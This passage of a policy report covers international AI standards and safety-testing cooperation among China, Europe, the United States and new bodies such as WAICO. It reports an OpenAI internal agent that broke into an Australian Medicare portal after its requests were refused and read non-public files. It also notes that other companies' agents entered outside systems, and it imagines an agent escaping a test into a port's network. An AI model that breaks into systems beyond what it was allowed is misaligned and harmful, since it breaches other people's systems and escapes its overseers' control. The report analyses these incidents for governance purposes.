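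According to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), China's national programme listed 344 AI standards by December, 64 more than in July. The standards vary greatly in how binding they are.

| Type | Force | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | Compulsory | Labels on AI-generated content |
| Voluntary national standard (GB/T) | Voluntary, but customers may demand it | Scoring how well an organisation manages AI risks |
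| National guiding document (GB/Z) | Guidance for technology that is still changing | Nine documents on AI agents |
| Sector standard | Applies to one industry | Collecting data to train robots |
| Association standard | Voluntary, from an industry body | Measuring how far a company has adopted AI |

A document can move up this list. Experts told the December meeting that the nine documents on agents might become voluntary standards after a trial, or mandatory ones where necessary. But at a workshop in April 2026, experts overwhelmingly criticised a draft on programming different makes of chip, because many chipmakers could not meet its requirements.

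A separate committee, TC260, writes cybersecurity standards and developed the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version appeared in September 2025. The non-binding framework covers risks from unemployment to the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, takes it as one sign that China's leaders are looking beyond censorship to a wider set of AI risks (in *EU–China relations at a crossroads, Vol. IV*, ed. di Carlo, 2025).

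GB/T 46347, the risk standard in the table, is an example of a voluntary standard that customers may come to require. It scores an organisation on six abilities, from planning for risks to reviewing them, and assigns a grade. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) reported that CESI was planning pilot assessments in software, internet, finance and defence. SESEC expects state-linked and large private customers to start asking suppliers for a grade. A German firm selling fraud-detection software to a bank in Shanghai could then lose the contract even if it had complied with the law.

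The standard takes its description of risk management from ISO/IEC 23894, which Europe has also adopted. SESEC concludes that a company could use one process for both China and the AI Act. That seems optimistic, because JTC 21 is writing a separate risk standard for the Act, which defines risk differently from ISO. The German firm could probably reuse its staff, records and much of its monitoring, but it would have to reassess its risks.

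### Turning Chinese standards into international ones

The Chinese committee openly aims to turn Chinese standards into international ones. It also wants other countries to adopt its AI benchmarks, including tests for artificial general intelligence. China Kennisnetwerk (2025), a Dutch network of China specialists, warns that China has enlisted companies, state institutions and diplomats to embed its standards in the world economy. The network urges Europe to treat standards as a geopolitical contest rather than a niche technical field.

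China's results in SC 42 have been modest so far. By December 2025, Chinese experts had led six of its roughly 40 published documents. Only two of the six are full international standards, one on data quality and one on organising knowledge for machines. The others are technical specifications or reports, which carry less weight. SESEC says Chinese experts convene two of SC 42's five working groups, but the committee's own plan from September 2025 listed only one.

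China has also adopted SC 42 standards whose drafting it did not lead, on terminology and on management systems. The European Commission ruled the management systems standard, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for the AI Act, so China is closer than Europe to the international text on that subject.

China's work on the risks of generative AI is less reassuring. It leads the SC 42 project on this subject, ISO/IEC TS 25568, but experts from Alibaba Cloud who contribute to the project are also drafting a Chinese standard. One of them told the December meeting that the Chinese standard would borrow the international framework but change the technical content too much to count as an adoption. Many of the Chinese experts wanted to publish their standard before the international document was ready. A foreign company could therefore follow the international document and still not meet a Chinese buyer's requirements.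 Europe has little ground to object, because it wrote its own quality management standard.

Yang Lei of CESI also told that meeting that China was moving towards a "closed-loop" system, in which domestic suppliers provide the chips, the models and the methods for testing them. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of exporting standards. If testing does become closed in this way, European institutes will find Chinese scores harder to interpret.

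How much Europe should worry about Chinese influence depends on whether the standards committees' rules work. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues accept that states and companies use standards bodies to advance their own interests (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). They argue that China can use the WTO's rule on international standards to justify imposing ITU standards, which Chinese companies largely promoted, on foreign firms in China. But they consider such misuse the exception and find that the most influential standards bodies still work well. Chinese companies do not seem to feel in control either. At a CESI symposium in Beijing in April 2026, participants discussed gaps in their alignment with international standards and their difficulty adapting to foreign rules.

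### Who checks models in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can check models. ISDP's *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), an interview with the French researcher Tom Abram, describes how the agency registers algorithms and AI models, especially those that could shape public opinion. Abram thinks Chinese rules put social stability and the Communist Party's control of information before individual rights. A foreign institute may therefore learn little from registration about whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon.

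The China AI Safety and Development Association is the country's closest equivalent to a safety institute. It was launched at the Paris summit in February 2025 as a counterpart to those in Britain, France and the United States. It is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and state think tanks, including Tsinghua University, and its main role is to represent China in discussions abroad. The British institute, by contrast, has its own testers and publishes results. A foreign institute that wanted a joint test with the association would have to find out which member would run it and whether the Cyberspace Administration would see the result.

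In 2024 a first group of 17 Chinese companies also signed voluntary safety commitments published by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. These commitments are company policies, like the safety frameworks of American developers, and they don't give foreign testers access to unreleased models.

### What Europe and China do together

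Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. European and Chinese standards officials, including some from CESI, compared their approaches to regulation there and looked for ways to cooperate on governance and testing. CEN-CENELEC (2026) announced no joint project. That is little progress for a long-running exchange. The EU and China held their first High-level Digital Dialogue, which covered AI and technical standards, in September 2020 and a second in September 2023.

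SESEC, a project funded by the European Commission, the European Free Trade Association and the three European standards bodies, provides a steadier link. It attends Chinese committee meetings and reports on which drafts are advancing. In its account of the December meeting, SESEC told European companies about the generative AI standard while the standard was still only a proposal. Few of these companies take part in the drafting, however. Siemens was the only foreign company that helped write the first two parts of China's standard on large language models.

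John Seaman fears that separate standards would push Europe and China towards decoupling and remove the technical basis for working together on safety. His October 2024 policy brief for the French institute Ifri, *AI and Technical Standardization in China and the EU*, recommends that each side state clearly where foreign companies may and may not take part in its domestic committees. It also recommends sending international work to established bodies such as ISO and IEC, enforcing the rules that protect them from improper influence, and working more closely with the United States. Clear rules on participation would cost little and would help companies on both sides, but CEN-CENELEC did not mention them among the topics in Shanghai.

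Arcesati is more worried about safety testing than about standards. A joint test could show China how to strengthen its own models or where a rival's systems are weak, and knowledge could reach the Chinese military. The AI Office and INESIA, the French institute, may therefore be reluctant to share expertise. A US trade blacklist that includes Chinese laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of AI may also deter Europeans from working with them.

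Arcesati still wants contact, mostly between scientists and other experts, because major agreements between the governments are out of reach. The chapter recommends that European governments openly support such exchanges and hire more people who understand China. It also suggests that the AI Office study advanced Chinese systems and talk to companies such as DeepSeek. Europe has a practical reason to do so, because DeepSeek's R1 model had serious security flaws when it came out in 2025 but fell below the size at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

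Abram makes a similar case for targeted cooperation and thinks Europe could learn from China's early rules on deepfakes and its registers of algorithms. The obstacles are China's use of AI for surveillance, economic rivalry and disagreement within Europe about how much to regulate.

In the same volume, the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, gives a Chinese view based on the dispute over TikTok. It complains that governments often present trade and strategic aims as security concerns. It asks for independent audits, mutual recognition agreements and objective criteria that apply to every company. Audits could settle whether an app keeps European data in Europe, but they would do less to reassure a European institute worried about what a Chinese partner might do with its test methods.

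### Washington and Beijing, September to November 2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks produced no concrete cooperation, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) announced. The two sides met that September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington.

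At the end of the visit, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements. The Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI", and promised the next exchange "by November" where the Chinese promised it "in November". Trump made clear that cooperation had limits, telling reporters "I'm not looking to open it up" because, he said, the United States was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

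In a speech reported on 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were setting up the channel, so it was apparently not yet working. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report, says he also expected an exchange of "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Trump told reporters the next day that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and Bessent described an understanding on military AI.

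| Subject | Source of the commitment | In a written statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments, September | Yes |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September | Yes |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's speech, November | Not in the September announcements |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks, 20 November | No text published |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview, 20 November | No |

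VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the military understanding. In China's official account, Xi makes a much vaguer call for AI to remain under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

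Bessent's wording leaves room for disagreement. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. If an officer approved a drone mission and software then chose the targets, the mission would meet the second standard but not the first. The memorandums between safety institutes are not binding either, but they give the partners a written text to refer to.

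Washington was tightening other controls at the same time. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This position is coherent because the leading country has more to lose from sharing, but a lead does not protect anyone from an accident in the other country's laboratory, or from a misunderstanding about one.

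Chinese scholars use that argument to defend cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. CISS, the Tsinghua centre where Xiao is deputy director, has published a text warning that either country could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation, and that neither gains if small groups can use AI to make biological weapons.

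### Which safety subjects rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues assess proposals for technical cooperation against four risks: the work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They judge that it is easier to cooperate on verification research and writing common protocols than on sharing infrastructure or evaluations. Each area includes both safer and more dangerous work, so the table divides them further.

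| Subject | What a rival could learn | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and steps in managing risk | Almost nothing that ISO does not already sell | Low |
| Format for incident reports | Which facts to send, but not the facts themselves | Low |
| Verification research | How to check a claim about a model or data centre | Low in open research, higher during inspections |
| Tests of languages, bias and false answers | How to measure ordinary failures | Low to moderate |
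| Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities | How to make its own models perform better | High |
| Test sets on weapons and hacking | Which tasks matter and what success looks like | Highest |

Sharing test sets on weapons is risky even if nobody shares a model. Suppose a British institute has written 200 questions about making a virus spread more easily. A reader could learn from the questions which steps experts find difficult, and from the marking guide how to solve them. A weapons programme could train a model until it scored well on the test. With only the scores, it could still work out which published model to start from.

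Sharing techniques for drawing out a model's abilities is a less obvious danger. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which helped testers but also improved its results on many ordinary tasks. A rival could use such a discovery at once. Some of these techniques are already public in the Network's guidance, so the risk comes mainly from sharing unpublished ones.

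Verification has the best precedents. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to check nuclear tests. The Open Skies Treaty later let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors limited to an agreed resolution, so inspectors could see tanks but not finer details. An AI equivalent might confirm how much computing power a company used for training without revealing the model. Inspectors would still see the building and perhaps its security systems, and a partner could cheat by planting a flaw in the verification tool. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

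An incident format is safe to share and looks easy by comparison, but the new channel will be of limited use until each side has some way to check what the other tells it. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and entered the network of a Chinese port, the port's engineers might see only an attack from the United States. Washington could use the channel to say when the agent got out, which systems it had reached, whether it was still running and how to stop it. A format agreed beforehand would save hours. But the port would also want to know which software flaw the agent had used, and those details could themselves be used for hacking. Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had launched a real attack might send the same one.

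The main weakness of this sorting is that it covers only danger, because Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to assess the benefits of each subject. The safest subjects may be the least useful. For example, a shared definition of "machine learning" will not stop anyone from making a virus. The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s over permissive action links, devices that prevent people from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. It shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union because both sides would be safer and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Some protections for AI, such as a method of stopping a runaway agent, might meet the same conditions. A filter that blocks questions about viruses probably would not, because its list of blocked subjects would resemble the test set.

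American, European and Chinese proposals already overlap on evaluation, the subject that is hardest to share safely. A Tsinghua scholar, as summarised by the newsletter aisafetychina, dismisses a sweeping agreement with the United States as "unrealistic" and prefers talks on terminology and risk frameworks, exercises based on imagined crises, channels for incidents, and technical exchanges on safety evaluation. Arcesati's list of low-risk topics includes emergency preparedness and testing frameworks, and Bessent expects to discuss testing practices.

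American and Chinese testers could start with the parts of testing that reveal little, such as how many times to repeat a test, how to report uncertainty and what to record. The Network has published its advice on these points, so a Chinese institute can follow it without joining. The testers could then run a harmless public benchmark on Kimi K3, which both sides can download, and check whether they get the same score.

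## Organisations with wide membership, from Shanghai to the United Nations

The Network publishes its testing advice, but most of the world's governments had no part in writing it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

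There are practical as well as moral reasons for wide membership. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers in Addis Ababa, the Network's ten members might never hear of it, because Ethiopia would have no agreed way to tell them. Exporters would also gain if more countries accepted the same test methods, and most countries are outside the Network. But few governments would trust a hundred others with a test set on weapons, so wide bodies are better suited to agreeing on vocabulary, incident reports and training than to examining unreleased models.

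### The organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". WAICO is not a UN agency, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

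The founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The others are Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela. No EU or G7 country signed. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and the total later reached 38.

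Signatories still have to approve the agreement at home. China was the first to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), published on 10 November. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it also says Russia's decree accepting the agreement took effect that day. It is therefore uncertain whether the organisation legally existed in early December.

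WAICO has a planned role in standards. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source software. The list does not include model testing. Klerk.ru adds that WAICO will help members to align their national strategies and run joint research and education projects, but these do not amount to a testing programme.

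"Harmonising" could mean that members adopt ISO and IEC standards unchanged, which would help exporters everywhere, or that they adopt Chinese standards as their common texts. It could also mean that they agree on how to vote in SC 42. WAICO itself would have no vote there, but its members' national bodies do if they belong to ISO or IEC. Ten WAICO countries could then block a draft as easily as ten EU countries can. Nothing suggests that they plan to, and Brazil, Indonesia and Kazakhstan have little reason to follow Beijing on every technical question.

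China has been more specific about development aid. Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and announced AI centres with regional groups including the African Union, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If the other 37 signatories shared the places equally, each would get about 27 a year. That could help a ministry with no AI specialists, but it would not be enough to build a testing institute.

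*When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules* (Xiong, 2026) defends these priorities, arguing that countries that do not build frontier systems first need the means to build, use and govern any AI at all. Xiong contrasts WAICO with the Global Partnership on AI, describing the latter as leaning towards frontier risk and safety standards. The partnership is linked to the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries. The contrast is too sharp, because Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both bodies, but Xiong's underlying complaint has some support. An academic study summarised in AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* (2026) compared WAICO with 15 existing bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones put development at the centre of its agenda.

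*Waico*, a commentary in The Business Times, argues that the organisation can shape how countries use AI even without formal authority. It would most likely do this through training. An official who learns to evaluate chatbots on a Chinese open model, with Chinese tools, will probably use the same tools when writing a procurement rule. Singapore hopes its own toolkit will have a similar effect.

### Brazil and Kenya belong to both sides

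Brazil signed the WAICO agreement five weeks after its Digital Partnership with the EU. As far as published material shows, neither obliges Brazil to prefer one side's standards, so for now it can take what it finds useful from both. It would face a choice if WAICO promoted a Chinese risk standard and Brazilian regulators began to rely on it. A Brazilian firm selling recruitment software in Portugal would then have to follow one method at home and another for the AI Act. Basing both methods on ISO/IEC texts would reduce duplication, since China and Europe already use the same international vocabulary.

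Serbia is even closer to both sides. Its standards body belongs to CEN and CENELEC, and its government is a founder of WAICO. India, by contrast, is not among WAICO's named signatories, and in February it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*.

Kenya is the only member of the institutes' Network among the 37 signatories that can be identified. The full list of founders comes from *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, published by Supercar Blondie, a car and technology site. The site is an unusual source on treaties, but its list matches the Reuters totals, and AI Central also names Kenya.

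Kenya's membership of both WAICO and the Network might worry Washington or London, which share findings about dangerous models with as few governments as possible. It probably changes little for now, since the ten fraud tasks that Kenya wrote for the Network would do little harm if shared with WAICO. Kenya could help both organisations by explaining to WAICO's members what a joint test involves, as no other WAICO signatory has taken part in the Network's exercises as a member. If the Network starts sharing unpublished test sets, however, its other members will have to decide whether Kenya should receive them.

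### Countries with few testers

Few governments in Africa or Southeast Asia could evaluate a frontier model on their own. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which grew from ten members to eleven when East Timor joined in 2025, has started with shared guidance. It published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and extended it to generative AI a year later. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN in 2025, led work on an ASEAN AI Safety Network.

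Singapore is the only ASEAN country in the institutes' Network and has the region's most developed testing tools. In late 2024 its digital regulator, IMDA, organised a red-teaming exercise in which people from nine Asian countries tested four language models for cultural bias, in English and in their own languages. This kind of work suits a country with few engineers, because a Vietnamese teacher can recognise an insulting stereotype that an engineer in London would miss, and can do so without access to an unreleased model.

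Pooling would save the most on shared equipment. If Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam each employed four testers and worked alone, each country would have to learn the software, pay for computing and write its own tasks before marking any answers. If Singapore ran the models, as it did for the Network, the twelve testers could spend most of their time on tasks and marking in their own languages. They would still depend on Singapore's choice of models and settings.

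At least seven ASEAN members have signed the WAICO agreement, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam, but Singapore is not among the named signatories. ASEAN is also due to get one of the cooperation centres Xi promised, and it has already worked with the European Commission on data transfers. Southeast Asian governments evidently do not think they have to choose between China and the EU. A regional network could test the models each partner promotes, if its members were willing to publish results that embarrassed either partner.

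Africa's part in these bodies depends heavily on Kenyan diplomacy. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* described Kenya as the first and only African member of the Network. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, was also one of six Africans on a 39-member UN advisory body on AI, according to InterMedia, which warns that a global position means little without a domestic foundation. InterMedia believes Kenya has understood this, but that is open to doubt, since Kenya joined a network of testing institutes without having one.

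Universities may provide some of the missing staff training that countries need before they can set up AI testing institutes. A UN-supported network for building AI skills began work in Geneva on 5 July 2026, and JKUAT (2026), a Kenyan university, announced that its AI centre was a founding member. The network does not test models.

### The United Nations and the standards bodies

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and review existing research. Their preliminary report, from July 2026, aims to weigh the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism.

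The panel's reviews could help those who write standards and test models, though it does neither itself. If it found that scores on hacking benchmarks predict real attacks poorly, SC 42 would have a reason not to base a requirement on them. The dialogue is a forum for governments, and the resolution scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Every UN member can attend, including the many countries that belong to neither the Network nor WAICO.

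ISO, IEC and ITU have had a formal alliance since 2001 to avoid duplicating each other's work. The Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024, called for standards bodies to cooperate on AI. The three have since opened a shared online database of AI standards. At a summit in Seoul in December 2025, they promised to pay more attention to human rights and to help more countries take part.

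The database helps an official in Lusaka find out that a standard on AI testing exists, but the official may still have to buy the text. Cooperation with ITU also involves governments directly, which widens participation but gives states more influence over technical choices than they have in ISO, where many national bodies are private.

### What governments proposed in autumn 2026

Supporters launched a call for control of frontier models at the UN General Assembly in September. Finland and Norway have also proposed an international body to monitor such models, which may be part of the same effort. Endorsing a call requires almost nothing of governments, but a monitoring body would need staff, an agreed way to measure danger and access to the models. It could get that access from developers or rely on reports from national institutes. If it relied on reports, it would learn only what CAISI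 was willing to share about American models.

Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to back it. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20, a group of the largest economies, set up in 2009 after the banking crisis. Mark Carney, who became Canada's prime minister in 2025, chaired that board from 2011 to 2018. The Financial Stability Board cannot make law, but its members commit to common financial standards, and officials from other countries review how well each member has carried them out.

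If Canada's board worked the same way, reviewers might ask whether Britain's institute keeps full logs of its tests, or whether China requires any test for biological weapons, and then publish the answers. Peer review can embarrass a government into fixing a gap without anyone having to hand over a model. But it works only once there are standards to review against, and no standard yet specifies which tests a frontier model must pass.

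Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, proposed in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December that a dedicated international standard-setting organisation, modelled partly on the boards that oversee global finance, fill that gap. Trager sees little hope that the United States and China will soon agree a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. In 2023 Trager and several colleagues had described a way to enforce international AI standards. An international organisation would certify countries rather than companies, and members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. That threat would work on a small exporter, but few countries could realistically shut out American or Chinese AI.

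The text that Emmanuel Macron's office announced in Paris on 9 November deals most directly with testing. According to Libnanews (2026), governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, support independent evaluations that cover malicious use and loss of control. Developers commit to disclosing known risks and planning ways to interrupt their models. A public directory would collect non-sensitive test results.

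The directory could help an institute that never sees a model before release, if someone other than the developer decides what counts as sensitive. Otherwise, a company could publish reassuring scores and withhold the rest. The announcement included no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on assessing risk, but stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

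Britain wants to take the subject to the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the British institute's help and wants to advance international standards. The G20 includes eight of the Network's ten members, all but Kenya and Singapore, and five of WAICO's founders: China, Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. But it has no laboratory or permanent secretariat, and its host has a large say in the agenda and the guest list. In 2025, for example, Donald Trump said he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit.

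The table separates what exists from what governments have only proposed.

| Body or text | State in early December 2026 | Role in standards | Role in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 signatories, approval under way | Harmonising them is a planned function | None listed |
| UN scientific panel | At work; preliminary report published | Its evidence could inform them | Reviews research, runs no tests |
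| UN global dialogue | Set up by resolution | Discussion | None |
| ISO, IEC and ITU cooperation | Database open | Coordinates existing work | None |
| Paris text | Announced, no timetable | None specified | Independent evaluations, public directory |
| Finnish and Norwegian monitoring body | Proposed | Would need agreed measures | Would need access to models or reports |
| Technology Stability Board | Proposed by Canada | Possibly peer review against common standards | Depends on its design |
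| Trager's standard-setting body | Proposed by a researcher | Would write them | Could specify methods |
| British G20 plan | Proposed for 2027 | Political backing for common standards | Offers the British institute's expertise |

### Why Washington objects

The American government opposes giving international bodies authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by such bodies to assert centralised control. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. At the UN this September, Trump also rejected worldwide regulation of AI.

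American officials object that AI policy is a matter for sovereign governments, and Kratsios also argued that a preoccupation with existential risk, among other things, impedes progress. Trump's reason for limiting cooperation with China is to preserve the American lead, a commercial and military concern. The sovereignty objection has some force against a body that could block a release, since American voters could not remove its officials. It is much weaker against the scientific panel, which can only publish reports.

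The United States takes part in SC 42, the Network and a dialogue with Beijing. Its government seems to accept common methods when Americans help write them and nobody can impose them. A Canadian board based on peer review would come closer to meeting those conditions than a monitoring body with inspectors.

European officials hope American politics will shift. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global pact, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times article. Henna Virkkunen said the Commission was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw an opening for talks with Congress but expected them to take time. Congress could require developers to allow independent tests if it overcame a presidential veto, but it cannot negotiate a treaty in the president's place.

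Other countries could set up a board without the United States to agree on test methods, collect incident reports and examine any model that a developer has published or put on sale. The board would struggle to get access to unreleased American models, since in September the White House kept even Britain from seeing them.

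## Arguments for and against cooperating outside one regulatory bloc

Governments that set up a board without the United States would have to persuade others that wide membership is worth the trouble. Supporters of wide membership usually make four claims: AI systems built in one country can do harm in another, a standard protects people only where developers follow it, countries follow a standard more readily if they helped to write it, and governments can limit cooperation to subjects that are safe to share. All four are partly true, but they support some kinds of cooperation much better than others.

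### Harm that crosses borders

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal rejected some requests, the agent found a way in and read public and non-public files.

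OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The delay in warning the government is more worrying. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review that followed its models' break-in at Hugging Face. It did not tell Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California earlier that month.

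The Tribune's *In world’s 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal* reports that the hack may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents entered outside systems, so the problem extends beyond one company.

Australia might not need foreign partners to deal with incidents like the OpenAI agent's breach of a government website, however, because it can make its own rules. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government plans a regulator that can evaluate models and penalise companies, and that the agent had broken no current Australian law. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that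 companies would have to report misbehaving models immediately, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says the review only asks officials to consider a reporting rule and gives no start date.

National rules would probably work on OpenAI, which wants to do business in Australia and says it would support mandatory reporting. They would work less well on a developer with no customers or staff there. Reporting also happens after the break-in, and only OpenAI, or an authority with power over it, could have contained the agent beforehand. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), describes such incidents as an "emerging global challenge" and offers to help work out how developers and governments should disclose them. Australia's membership of the Network brought it no earlier warning. The breach is therefore a good argument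 for common rules on containing and reporting agents, but a much weaker one for more joint tests of finished models.

### Standards that developers follow

If OpenAI had followed a strict standard on containing agents, the Medicare portal would have been safer no matter which country had written the standard. Opponents of wide cooperation can accept this and still argue that the EU does not need partners to spread its rules. Foreign companies that want European customers have to meet the AI Act, and many may find it cheaper to sell one version everywhere, which researchers call the Brussels effect. The Nairobi company that sells exam-scoring software to a school in Lisbon might sell the same product at home, giving Kenya European protections without any negotiation.

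The spread of European rules through market power depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal model with no customers. Where European rules are expensive to follow, a developer can also make a separate version for Europe or keep the product out. Market power is therefore a poor way to spread rules on what happens inside a laboratory, though it works well for rules on recruitment software.

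The claim is also weak because following a standard achieves little if the standard requires little. Even if every country used ISO/IEC 42001, for example, it would not keep a dangerous model off the market.

### Countries that help to write the text

The evidence that countries follow standards they helped write is mixed. EU member states and China both help write SC 42's texts, yet Europe and China have each taken their own approach on some subjects, and China has adopted some texts whose drafting it did not lead. It is also hard to tell whether helping to write standards makes countries more likely to follow them, because the countries that send experts tend to be those whose companies already want certificates.

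The more modest claim that governments resist rules made without them is easier to defend. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the UN in September that countries should "shape AI development rather than be passively shaped by it" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, 2026). Many countries outside the Network have joined an organisation of their own, WAICO. Taking part also trains people. A Kenyan engineer who has written test tasks can explain a testing standard to a ministry in Nairobi, though a training course might teach the same skills for less money.

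### Subjects that are safe to share

Governments can agree on vocabulary or a format for incident reports, even with a rival, without sharing their test sets on weapons. But the choice of partner can do damage even when the subject is harmless. In late 2023 the Biden administration effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates because both had close technology ties with Chinese firms. *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, explains that the ban stalled or delayed flagship projects. The second Trump administration eased it, and the Emirati company G42 sold sensitive holdings linked to China to reassure Washington. A European official might fear similar treatment after signing even an innocuous document with Beijing.

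That fear is probably exaggerated for standards work. American officials worried that chips in the Gulf could end up in China, and committee meetings don't create that risk. Americans also sit on SC 42 with Chinese experts, and their government has opened its own AI dialogue with Beijing. Still, the danger cannot be ruled out. Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* lists unpredictable American policy, especially on China, as a barrier to cooperation. European governments could lower the risk by publishing what they discuss with Chinese partners and by sending people who have no access to secret test results.

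### Ten strict countries or forty lenient ones

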